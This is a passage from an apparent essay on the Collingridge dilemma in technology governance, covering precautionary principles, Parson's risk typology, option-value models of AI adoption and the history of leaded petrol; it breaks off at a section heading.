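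Courts don't fill this gap very well. Wildavsky admired traditional personal-injury law as a form of resilience, because judges fitted the remedy to the harm after it happened. He regretted the move towards strict liability, under which a company may have to pay even if it was not at fault, because he thought this made the law more like regulation. Short answers that injury law has not effectively deterred companies from causing harms that show up years later. By then the company may have closed, and a sick person may be unable to prove which product was responsible.

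Irreversible harm is a more basic problem, because people can't undo it with what they learn from the mistake. Short warned in 1990 that damage to the biosphere might be approaching a point beyond which it could not recover. Wildavsky's best reply is that doing nothing can cause irreversible harm too, as when a patient dies while regulators hold back a good drug. Almost any technology could conceivably lead to some permanent harm, so a rule against every such possibility would forbid nearly everything. This defeats the case for a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that trial and error can handle a particular irreversible danger. Wildavsky seems to have recognised this, since his letter recommended guarding in advance against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils.

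Van de Poel's conditions are more useful here. Laboratory tests can catch some permanent harms before anyone outside is at risk, and containment can limit other harms to a small area or a few people. Those people bear the risk for everybody else, which makes approval, protection and compensation especially important. Containment doesn't work for substances like CFCs, which spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them.

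People may also come to depend on a technology before they learn what is wrong with it, as families in suburbs without a railway did with the car. The best response, which Wildavsky, Collingridge and van de Poel would all accept in some form, is to keep alternatives in use so that no single technology becomes dominant. But somebody has to pay for those alternatives, or limit the leading technology, before anyone has established that it does harm. For a city in 1908, this might have meant protecting and funding its tram lines every year as car use grew, without knowing whether it would need them.

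## Restricting a technology before its harms are established

Some harms appear too late, or do too much permanent damage, for people to learn about them safely through use. For this reason, some writers would restrict certain technologies before anyone has shown that they are dangerous. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A new technology may do serious harm that nobody can yet demonstrate.
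2. By the time the evidence is good, changing the technology will be slow and expensive, and some of the harm may be permanent.
3. A restriction that proves unnecessary costs people some benefits, but a government can lift it.
4. So restricting too much is usually an easier mistake to correct than restricting too little.
5. So people should accept some excess control early on.

Collingridge reasoned similarly when he preferred the option that would do the least harm if it proved wrong. The argument depends heavily on step 3, because restrictions can also be hard to remove, and people may never get back the benefits they lost.

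People can sometimes act against a harm before they know what it is, because they can tell how hard it would be to undo. The European Environment Agency gives the examples of CFCs and PCBs, a group of oily industrial chemicals. Both were artificial, lasted a very long time and spread easily. A regulator could have worked out from the start that if either caused a problem, it would take many years to go away. Screening out chemicals that persist and build up in living things would make future surprises smaller, though it would also block some harmless products.

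Waiting for evidence works especially badly when nobody is looking for it. Vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry based its early position on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, made the best-known philosophical case for early caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He thought older ethics could ignore the distant future because people had so little power over it. His essay *Technology and Responsibility* describes how the ancient Greeks saw the sea as inexhaustible, however much they fished. Modern technology can alter the whole planet and human biology, often irreversibly, and its effects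 reach further into the future than anyone can predict.

Hans Jonas concluded that people must keep the effects of their actions "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", as Bertrand Guillaume (2019) quotes him in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. Because people can't predict those effects, he proposed a *heuristics of fear*, in which people faced with differing forecasts should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe". People may gamble with their own savings, but Jonas thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. His argument is therefore strongest for threats to human survival. It offers less guidance about technologies such as leaded petrol, which did enormous damage but posed no such threat.

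The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes to Harris and Holm (2002) the objection that people who always give alarming evidence extra weight will end up with a distorted picture of the world. Defenders reply that regulators and scientists have different aims. A scientist can suspend judgement on whether a chemical causes cancer, but a regulator has to decide whether factories may use it in the meantime. This reply works if people use Jonas's rule only to decide what to do, and not to judge what is true.

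A harder objection to answer is that a restriction might also lead to catastrophe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. Someone who acts on the worst forecast then faces a forecast of catastrophe whether or not the technology is restricted, and has to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

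Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a line quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. That is a fair defence, but it means a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

Jonas's politics drew more criticism than his ethics. He considered whether averting an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny, or even a "noble lie" to the public, and some readers called him an authoritarian. Dinneen (2014) argues in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas meant these passages to frighten people into changing voluntarily, before a crisis forced them to. Even on this reading, his approach gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses which forecasts the public hears.

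### Weak and strong precaution

Dinneen says that Jonas is generally thought to have laid the foundation for the precautionary principle, though he never used the term. The principle's many versions differ greatly in what they require. The weak version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but does not specify what a government should do.

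In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, the Wingspread statement. It says that people *should* take precautions against threats to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. In the strongest form, nobody may go ahead until they have proved the activity safe.

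As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, shifting the burden of proof to developers need not mean demanding certainty that a technology is safe. Developers could be required to show safety to an agreed standard, as drug companies are before they sell a medicine. This would also give them a reason to look for harm.

Critics call the weak precautionary principle trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong one incoherent because precautions can themselves do harm. If Britain had banned cars in 1908, for example, its cities would have kept more horses, which injured people and fouled the streets. A government that banned every plausible threat to health would have had to ban both cars and horses.

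The charge of triviality is weak because officials have been slow to act. In the European Environment Agency's case studies, effective action usually came many years or decades after a problem was identified, and in some cases more than a century after.

The philosopher Daniel Steel takes the charge of incoherence more seriously. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he says that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, and gives two tests for this. The first is consistency, which means that the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. A ban on cars fails this test if the horses replacing them would pose an equally plausible and serious threat. The second is efficiency, which means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the first test. These tests rule out self-defeating precautions, but people still have to decide how much evidence is enough to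 act on.

Even when everyone agrees on the stakes, it may be unclear which option is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hansson (1997), in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss valued at 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss valued at 12.

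| If this is true | Loss from adding the chemical | Loss from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical saves the lake | 5 | 12 |
| The lake recovers anyway | 5 | 0 |
| The lake dies anyway | 17 | 12 |

Someone who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome should do nothing, because the largest possible loss is then 12, compared with 17 if the chemical is added. Someone who follows minimax regret should add the chemical, because adding it is at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could be 7 worse than adding it. Hansson thinks the first rule is the truly precautionary one. Others prefer the second because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

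### Parson's six kinds of risk

Early restriction is most useful where the dilemma is most severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compares risks from roughly the past half century. Parson asks whether people knew enough about each risk to choose a response, and whether they had the skill, legal authority and political support to carry it out. He finds three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that have been harder to manage.

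| Kind of risk | Examples | Early knowledge | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed better* | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Smoke and other known pollutants | Good | Moderate: industries resist, but known rules work |
| Precaution built into the system | Airliners, nuclear reactors | Limited: serious failures are rare and complex | Strong: few operators, many safeguards |
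| Risk from research itself | Genetic engineering experiments, particle colliders | Very poor | Very strong: public funders can stop the work |
| *Harder to manage* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog from car exhaust, acid rain | Poor until the technology is widespread | Weak: established industries resist |
| Risk driven by social response | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Poor: it depends on what people do | Weak: rules must reach many users |
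| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI | Poor: one name covers many things | Weak: rules easily miss their target |

The first kind is manageable because new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. As Parson puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A chemist can work out much of what a new engine will emit without knowing how widely it will be used. Supporters of controls often lose the first political fights, but their case gets stronger as pollution grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Controls that arrive this way count as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

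Engineers make up for limited knowledge of aircraft and reactors by adding safeguards, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. In research, governments can act on even less knowledge. Scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the risks, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

By contrast, petrol cars were already familiar when they were found to cause harm in a new way. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust, around 1950, millions of people depended on cars. Parson concludes that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts difficulty better than a new technology does.

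Social responses to a technology are hard to forecast even in simple cases. When cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. These responses are also hard to control, because a government has to regulate what millions of people do with a product and may restrict their freedom.

Restrictions on loosely defined technologies are also hard to target. Parson says researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research by making small changes to their methods. He includes AI in this group, and suggests that the group may just be an extreme form of the previous one.

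One technology can pose several kinds of risk. The car's smoke was a familiar problem, smog was a new one, and the growth of suburbs was a social response. The typology is therefore more useful for sorting a technology's risks than for deciding whether the technology as a whole is manageable.

### How far to trust the typology

Parson says the six kinds only illustrate conditions that made risks easier or harder to manage. He chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, and most concern the environment, health or safety in rich democracies. A proper test would sort new risks first and then check which proved hard to manage.

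That would be difficult, because nobody can classify a risk as "newly discovered" before discovering it. The European Environment Agency's warning signs, such as persistence, help because a regulator can check them without knowing how a chemical does harm.

Climate change also doesn't fit the pattern. Scientists have understood its basic cause for more than a century, yet governments have found it extremely hard to control. Parson acknowledges this exception and blames the interests that oppose controls. Familiar risks can evidently be very hard to manage when enough of the economy depends on the technology that causes them.

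Collingridge used nuclear power as a leading example of the dilemma, but Parson counts its safety record as a success. Parson cites estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards and would eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, more than three times the estimated total for Chernobyl. This comparison is about safety, though, and Collingridge was asking how easily a society could change course.

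The safeguards may also have done great harm. Parson allows that such systems may be too cautious. Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution. If they are even roughly right, excess precaution has caused far more deaths than reactor accidents have.

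A good record can also be due to luck, as Parson concedes. An activity with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 45% chance of getting through forty years without one. Luck is a poor explanation for the safety of airliners, because they make so many flights and investigators learn from smaller failures. It is much harder to rule out for research. The early genetic engineering experiments and the particle colliders both went ahead without catastrophe, but if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of one, there would still have been an 81% chance that both turned out well.

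### Earlier controls and more power for experts

Parson expects more risks of the harder kinds, and proposes that risk assessors consider dangers that science has not yet established, including those arising from how people might want to use a new capability, while being explicit about their uncertainty. Parson also proposes that governments be readier to impose controls before they know exactly which controls they need. They might restrict some research or forbid particular uses of a technology in advance.

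His example is gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of people are altering microbes at home, a government can do little to supervise them. It has to act earlier, while it can still influence the research and the sale of dangerous tools, or hope that nothing goes wrong.

Because early controls are based on limited knowledge, Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. Legislatures can rarely make such changes quickly, so he would give expert bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover.

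Parson concedes that this would move power from elected bodies to technical ones. It would raise questions about who would hold the experts accountable and how companies could challenge their decisions. It would also break with the presumption that research may proceed unless there is a strong, established reason to stop it. Parson considers the shift real but gradual, and sees it as a middle way between ineffective regulation and broad bans.

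Collingridge expected experts to share the outlook of the organisations that employ them, so a body that both defines a danger and regulates it may be slow to notice its own mistakes. Publishing its evidence and funding outside critics would help, but would also delay the quick adjustments that Parson wants.

### When the early rule becomes the problem

Winter and Bullock object that regulation tends to be "sticky", meaning a government may struggle to change course once it has committed to an approach. One of their examples of a failed early rule is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

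In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of recordings. Music companies feared that people would stop buying the originals. According to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), Congress required makers or importers of digital music recorders to pay 2% of each machine's price into a fund for the music industry. The machines also had to block copies of copies. In return, people could copy music for their own use without being sued.

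Congress had prepared for digital tape, but it never caught on with the public, who began copying music on computers instead. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, the Act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything on a computer's hard drive. In 1999 an appeals court therefore ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, and accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The fund held more than $5 million in 2000 and was empty by 2015, but the Act is still law.

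The case is better evidence that early rules can miss their target than that they become entrenched. The Act did little to hold back digital music, and the mistake was avoidable. Authors Alliance argues that any technologist in 1992 could have told Congress that digital music would not stay on music equipment. But the Act did give the music industry a financial stake in the levy. Record labels and music publishers received about 55% of the fund, and the industry went to court to extend the levy to new devices.

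Early rules can also be easy to fix when they hurt someone powerful. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that its new law covered many ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Carmakers and their customers could see how the mistake would affect them. An excessive ban may be harder to notice if it prevents a product from being invented, because nobody lobbies for a product that doesn't exist.

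Supporters of early control reply that legislators can write reviews and expiry dates into the rules. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, though they often work well in other countries. Frequent updates don't help much if the rule measures the wrong thing. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and raised the limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could get the same power by linking many cheap computers. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

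An expiry date is stronger than a review because the rule lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. But a total ban produces no experience of the technology in use, so when it expires, legislators may know little more than when they passed it. A restriction that allows small, closely monitored trials gives them better grounds for deciding whether to renew it.

Expiry dates carry their own risk, because an industry can end a useful rule by blocking its renewal. Whether a rule should lapse by default depends on which would be harder to undo, wrongly ending it or wrongly keeping it. A levy on tape recorders can safely lapse, but a pause on experiments that might release a dangerous virus should continue until someone votes to end it.

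## What the ability to reverse a decision is worth

People who want early restrictions on a technology hope to know more by the time they revisit the decision. Supporters of trial and error reply that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so a society that waits may stay ignorant. Since the 1970s, economists have studied this disagreement with models that calculate the value of being able to reverse a decision. Collingridge admitted that correctable decisions usually cost extra, and these models can help work out how much extra is worth paying.

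### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. The owner can develop it now or later, but can't restore it afterwards. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

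Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its expected value and treat that figure as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. They overlook that waiting would let them later pick whichever option has turned out better.

*Quasi-option value* is what that later choice is worth. Let *D* be the future benefit of developing the land and *N* the future benefit of leaving it alone. In the form that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it:

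quasi-option value = E[max(*D*, *N*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*N*])

E means the average weighted by probability, and max means the larger of the two. The first term is what planners can expect if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose now, using averages. The difference is never negative, because planners can always ignore what they learn.

An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis explains that the idea applies only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more. Delay gains nothing if there is no chance to learn more.

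Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat quasi-option value as a kind of tax that planners who work with averages should charge against immediate development. Even when this value is positive, development may still be the better choice after planners subtract it.

Investors use a similar idea, the value of being able to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that the two values are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) disagreed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, because the investor's option value also includes a gain from postponement that would exist even if the future were certain. Delay can therefore be valuable for reasons other than learning.

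### A two-period example

In this invented example, a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of also causing harm of 50 in the second.

If people deploy the technology at once and can never withdraw it, they can expect 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, where the 15 is 30% of 50.

If they wait for one period while researchers settle whether the technology is harmful, they lose the first period's benefit of 10. In the second period they deploy it only if it is safe, for an expected benefit of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is therefore worth 2 more than launching immediately. The quasi-option value is all 7, because without the research a second-period launch would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, and they would do better to abandon the technology and get 0.

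But the harm may only become apparent through use. If so, they learn nothing by waiting. They face the same odds a period later, decline to deploy and end up with 0, so irreversible deployment is the better choice.

Finally, suppose people can withdraw the technology at an exit cost of *c*, and they learn from the first period of use whether harm is coming. They get 10 in the first period and can expect 7 from the second, but have a 30% chance of paying *c*. The expected total is 17 − 0.3*c*, which is more than an informative wait yields if *c* is below about 33. Collingridge called this exit cost the control cost.

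| Choice in period one | If research can reveal the harm | If only use can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with no way back | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 7 | 0 |
| Deploy, with exit cost *c* (up to 40) | 17 − 0.3*c* | 17 − 0.3*c* |

The last row stops at 40 because keeping a harmful technology for the second period causes a net loss of 40, the harm of 50 minus the benefit of 10. If leaving costs more than 40, people will sensibly keep a technology they know to be harmful, which is the simplest form of the power problem.

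In the table, reversible deployment with an exit cost of 10 is worth 14. If only use can reveal the harm, the next best choice is worth 5, so people should be willing to give up as much as 9 for a design they can withdraw. If research could also reveal the harm, waiting would be worth 7, so the ability to withdraw the design would add only 7.

The example favors deployment by assuming that the first period of use does no damage and that people always notice the danger in time. If a harmful technology did damage before anyone noticed, that damage would be added to the exit cost, and the total would have to stay below 33. If the first period had only a 50% chance of revealing the danger, the highest acceptable exit cost would fall to about 27.

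### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" when it doesn't require development, and "dependent" when it does. An oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off the Californian coast until it drills exploratory wells, but botanists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought learning about environmental harms was usually more like the botanists' case.

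Researchers could study in laboratories what the lead in car fuel does to the body, but only decades of driving could show how cars would change the shape of cities. Whether to wait or to start using a technology therefore depends on the harm, and the answer may differ between two harms of the same technology.

Even where people can learn a technology's effects only by using it, they may not need to use it widely. If a few test wells would reveal enough, the argument for learning by doing supports drilling only those wells. It supports a full launch only if small trials reveal little.

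Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, modelled a decision maker who can learn both from research and from developing. They found that the chance to learn by developing can lead people to preserve more. Someone who expects little from research alone may see no point in holding any land back. If a partial project would also provide information, they may build part of a holiday village, for example, and keep the rest of the land until the results are in.

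### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to generative AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

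Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people a little more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this happens at the same speed however many sectors have switched. A sector should then switch when its gain this year is greater than the product of three numbers:

- the chance that a disaster arrives this year
- the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back
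- the total loss if it were stuck

As confidence grows and the technology improves, sectors with larger possible losses pass this test too. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

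If a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its possible damage also grows faster, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay makes less difference to the total. With smaller damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

These timescales depend heavily on the chosen figures. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so sectors give up almost nothing by waiting at first. In the slower-growing case, the adoption rule implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years. The 3.8% figure is just below the 4% rate at which the model discounts the future, and near that rate waiting loses almost nothing and adoption falls towards zero. The argument for gradual adoption doesn't depend on these figures, but they are a poor guide to how many years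 AI adoption should take.

Firms that ignore part of the damage a new technology does to others will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use sector by sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Gans: adopt in order to learn

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that learning about a technology's harms doesn't depend on using it. Gans calls such learning "lab learning" and thinks it works poorly where AI interacts with human behaviour. In schools, for example, generative AI may make students harder to assess and so less motivated, but it may also give them personal tutoring. Laboratory studies can detect the direct effects, but not how students and teachers adjust to one another over time.

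In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. If they have adopted half of the uses, for example, the chance of discovering the harm is 50%.

If people can withdraw AI at no cost, they should adopt it fully or not at all. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm is 50, this time in every period of use, with no discounting. On present evidence alone, people should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If they also count the value of what they would learn from using it, they should adopt it whenever the chance is below a third. When the chance is between 20% and a third, they accept an expected loss in the first period to gain that information.

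If people can't withdraw a technology once they adopt it, expecting to learn from its use makes optimists (those who would adopt it on present evidence) more careful and pessimists bolder. With a 15% chance of harm, people who expect to learn nothing would adopt it fully, while people who expect to learn should start at about 71% of full scale. With a 22% chance, those who expect to learn nothing would not adopt it at all, while those who expect to learn should start at about 44%. The table gives Gans's general results.

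| How people learn | They can withdraw AI | They can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slower, pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slower, pessimists no change |

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about caution than about where evidence comes from. Their models lead to different advice because they include different kinds of learning, and neither model can be used to determine which kind is more common.

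Gans's case for speed also depends on the harm showing up soon after people adopt the technology. A hundred million users in one year can reveal a rare side effect that would not show up among a thousand. But if the harm takes a long time to appear, faster adoption mostly increases the number of people exposed before anyone finds out.

### Combining the two kinds of learning

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Some side effects appear only after the technology has been used widely enough and for long enough. The model also includes a firm that may know more than its regulator and that cares more about the gains, or less about the harm, than society does.

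Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. It revises the limit as evidence comes in and doesn't tax or penalise the firm below it.

They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. Part of the reason is that a firm of this kind wants to expand more than society wants it to. If it chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has bad news or is waiting to see whether any comes, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the limit later. But the model assumes that nobody can ever scale a technology back, so it can't be used to estimate what the ability to do so would be worth.

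Waiting may teach people very little if nobody is doing research. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, therefore models safety knowledge as something an AI company has to build with its own computing power. The company initially gives 50% of that power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance to 51%. In a scenario that assumes a 25% chance, moving computing power this way cuts it to 14%.

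These figures follow from judgements about risk that Li Gan put into the model, so they aren't estimates of the real danger. The model is more useful for showing that a pause and a research programme are separate decisions. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the risks at each level for longer.

### Where the models fall short

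All these models need probabilities, which people facing a new technology often don't have. In the two-period example, irreversible deployment is better than waiting to learn more only if the chance of harm is below 25%. As with the large and small power plants, the choice depends on a number that Collingridge thought nobody could justify. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo, who allow for much that the regulator doesn't know, assume the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is bad.

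If the exit cost is below 10, reversible deployment beats an informative wait whatever the chance of harm, because the first period's benefit more than covers that cost. This supports Collingridge's preference for cheap correction. But the limit of 10 also has to cover any damage done before people notice the problem, and under ignorance nobody can be sure that it will. Starting small helps because it usually limits both the damage and the exit cost.

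Another weakness is that most of the models have one decision maker who weighs everybody's gains and losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study two competing firms. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if either firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

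A firm can have good reason to race even when society would gain by waiting, because it counts only its own lost profits. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but in this model it never entirely rules out a race.

The models' most serious gap for the Collingridge dilemma is how they treat the exit cost. Gans makes leaving either free or impossible. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of getting stuck, however long it has used the technology and however many other sectors have switched. But entrenchment makes leaving harder as other people and firms adjust to the technology. Suppose withdrawal costs 10 after one period of use and doubles every period after that. If the harm takes three periods to appear, people who expected an exit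 cost of 10 will have to pay 40.

The wide use that reveals a technology's harms also makes the technology harder to abandon, which weakens Gans's case for rapid adoption. Gans recognises a version of this problem. By the time a harm appears, the leading type of AI may be so far ahead that regulators have no practical alternative to offer, so Gans recommends public funding for rival designs that the market neglects. This funding would make it easier to switch later. How much to spend depends on how quickly switching becomes harder. That rate varies between technologies, and people can learn it only from cases where a society has tried to abandon one.

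## Phase-outs of leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos

Many countries have ended the use of leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos after industries had relied on them for decades. These cases test the power problem by showing how long late change took and what it cost. They are a lenient test because governments at least partly succeeded in all three, and because people replaced a material while keeping the product. Drivers, for example, kept their cars, roads and suburbs after giving up leaded petrol.

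Ending a technology can involve three tasks. Governments have to stop new use, which may mean fighting an industry in court. Somebody has to pay for a substitute. And people have to remove what they have already installed or released, or live with it. For the same technology, one of these tasks can be easy and another very hard.

### The warnings about leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful cars, but their engines "knocked", meaning the fuel ignited too early. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the petrol prevented this. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the companies kept the word "lead" out of the corporation's name and advertising.

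Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL* that people had blended alcohol with petrol to prevent engine knock well before Midgley discovered that lead did too. Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised it there, though he expected alcohol made from farm waste to cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925 he and his superior were telling the public that scientists knew of no alternative to lead.

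In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the companies whether they had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had given it "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. In October 1924 making the additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and gave 35 others severe symptoms. New York State then banned the sale of leaded petrol.

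In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington that lasted less than seven hours. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who spoke for the industry, said there was no evidence of danger to the public. His opponents wanted the companies to show that the additive was safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that people could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop very gradually, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". His prediction is close to the dilemma that Collingridge published in 1980.

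Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months they studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. But they warned that wider use or longer exposure might prove harmful, and urged the Public Health Service to seek money for long-term studies, which it never carried out.

The information problem therefore explains only part of what went wrong. In 1925 nobody could prove that small doses of lead harmed the public. But experts had identified the poison and predicted how it would reach people and how slowly the harm would appear. Officials didn't need proof to pay for research, or to spend a second day of the conference on alternatives, as the Surgeon General had intended.

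### Kehoe's forty years

For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors funded the research on the additive. Kehoe directed much of it, in a laboratory the manufacturers had paid for. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and could not be very harmful. Critics replied that these workers had breathed the same air as those who did handle it. Kehoe eventually accepted this and tested farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in them too, and took this as evidence that such amounts were natural and safe.

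This reasoning has two gaps. Pollution can put a substance in everyone's body, and a common substance can still do harm. The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed the first gap in 1965. While measuring the age of the Earth, he had found that lead from human activity kept contaminating his samples. He then studied Greenland ice, ancient mummies and fish from the deep Pacific, and his team concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. A journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and Kehoe recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, and afterwards lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service.

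Genus and Stirling report that when a few experts dominate a field, this is now known as the "Kehoe" problem. Collingridge and his colleagues wrote about lead several times. Collingridge and Douglas (1984) used the case of lead to compare models of how expert advice enters policy, and lead is one of three case studies in Reeve's *The role of experts in policy making* (1985).

The history of lead fits Collingridge and Reeve's two patterns fairly well, with too little criticism followed by too much. Between 1926 and 1965 American policy was settled and hardly anyone outside the industry checked Kehoe's work. Afterwards, companies attacked each new study, and British officials treated the dispute as a reason to wait. In 1980 a British government committee under Professor Lawther said it could reach no clear conclusions about small amounts of lead. Some scientists sincerely doubted the danger.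 In a history of leaded petrol, Sutton quotes a pollution researcher who recalled in 2015 that the chemist Derek Bryce-Smith "justifiably" had "a bee in his bonnet" about lead, but that street measurements had given no firm evidence of a significant health problem.

Ethyl also worked to keep its market. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained its additive, and the company would not let dealers sell it wholesale if they cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels. The Supreme Court ruled against Ethyl in 1940, but by then the main brand of alcohol blend had failed. As leaded petrol became entrenched, engineers also forgot the alternatives. A researcher at MIT who began studying alcohol fuel in 1974 was unaware of any similar earlier work.

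### How governments ended leaded petrol

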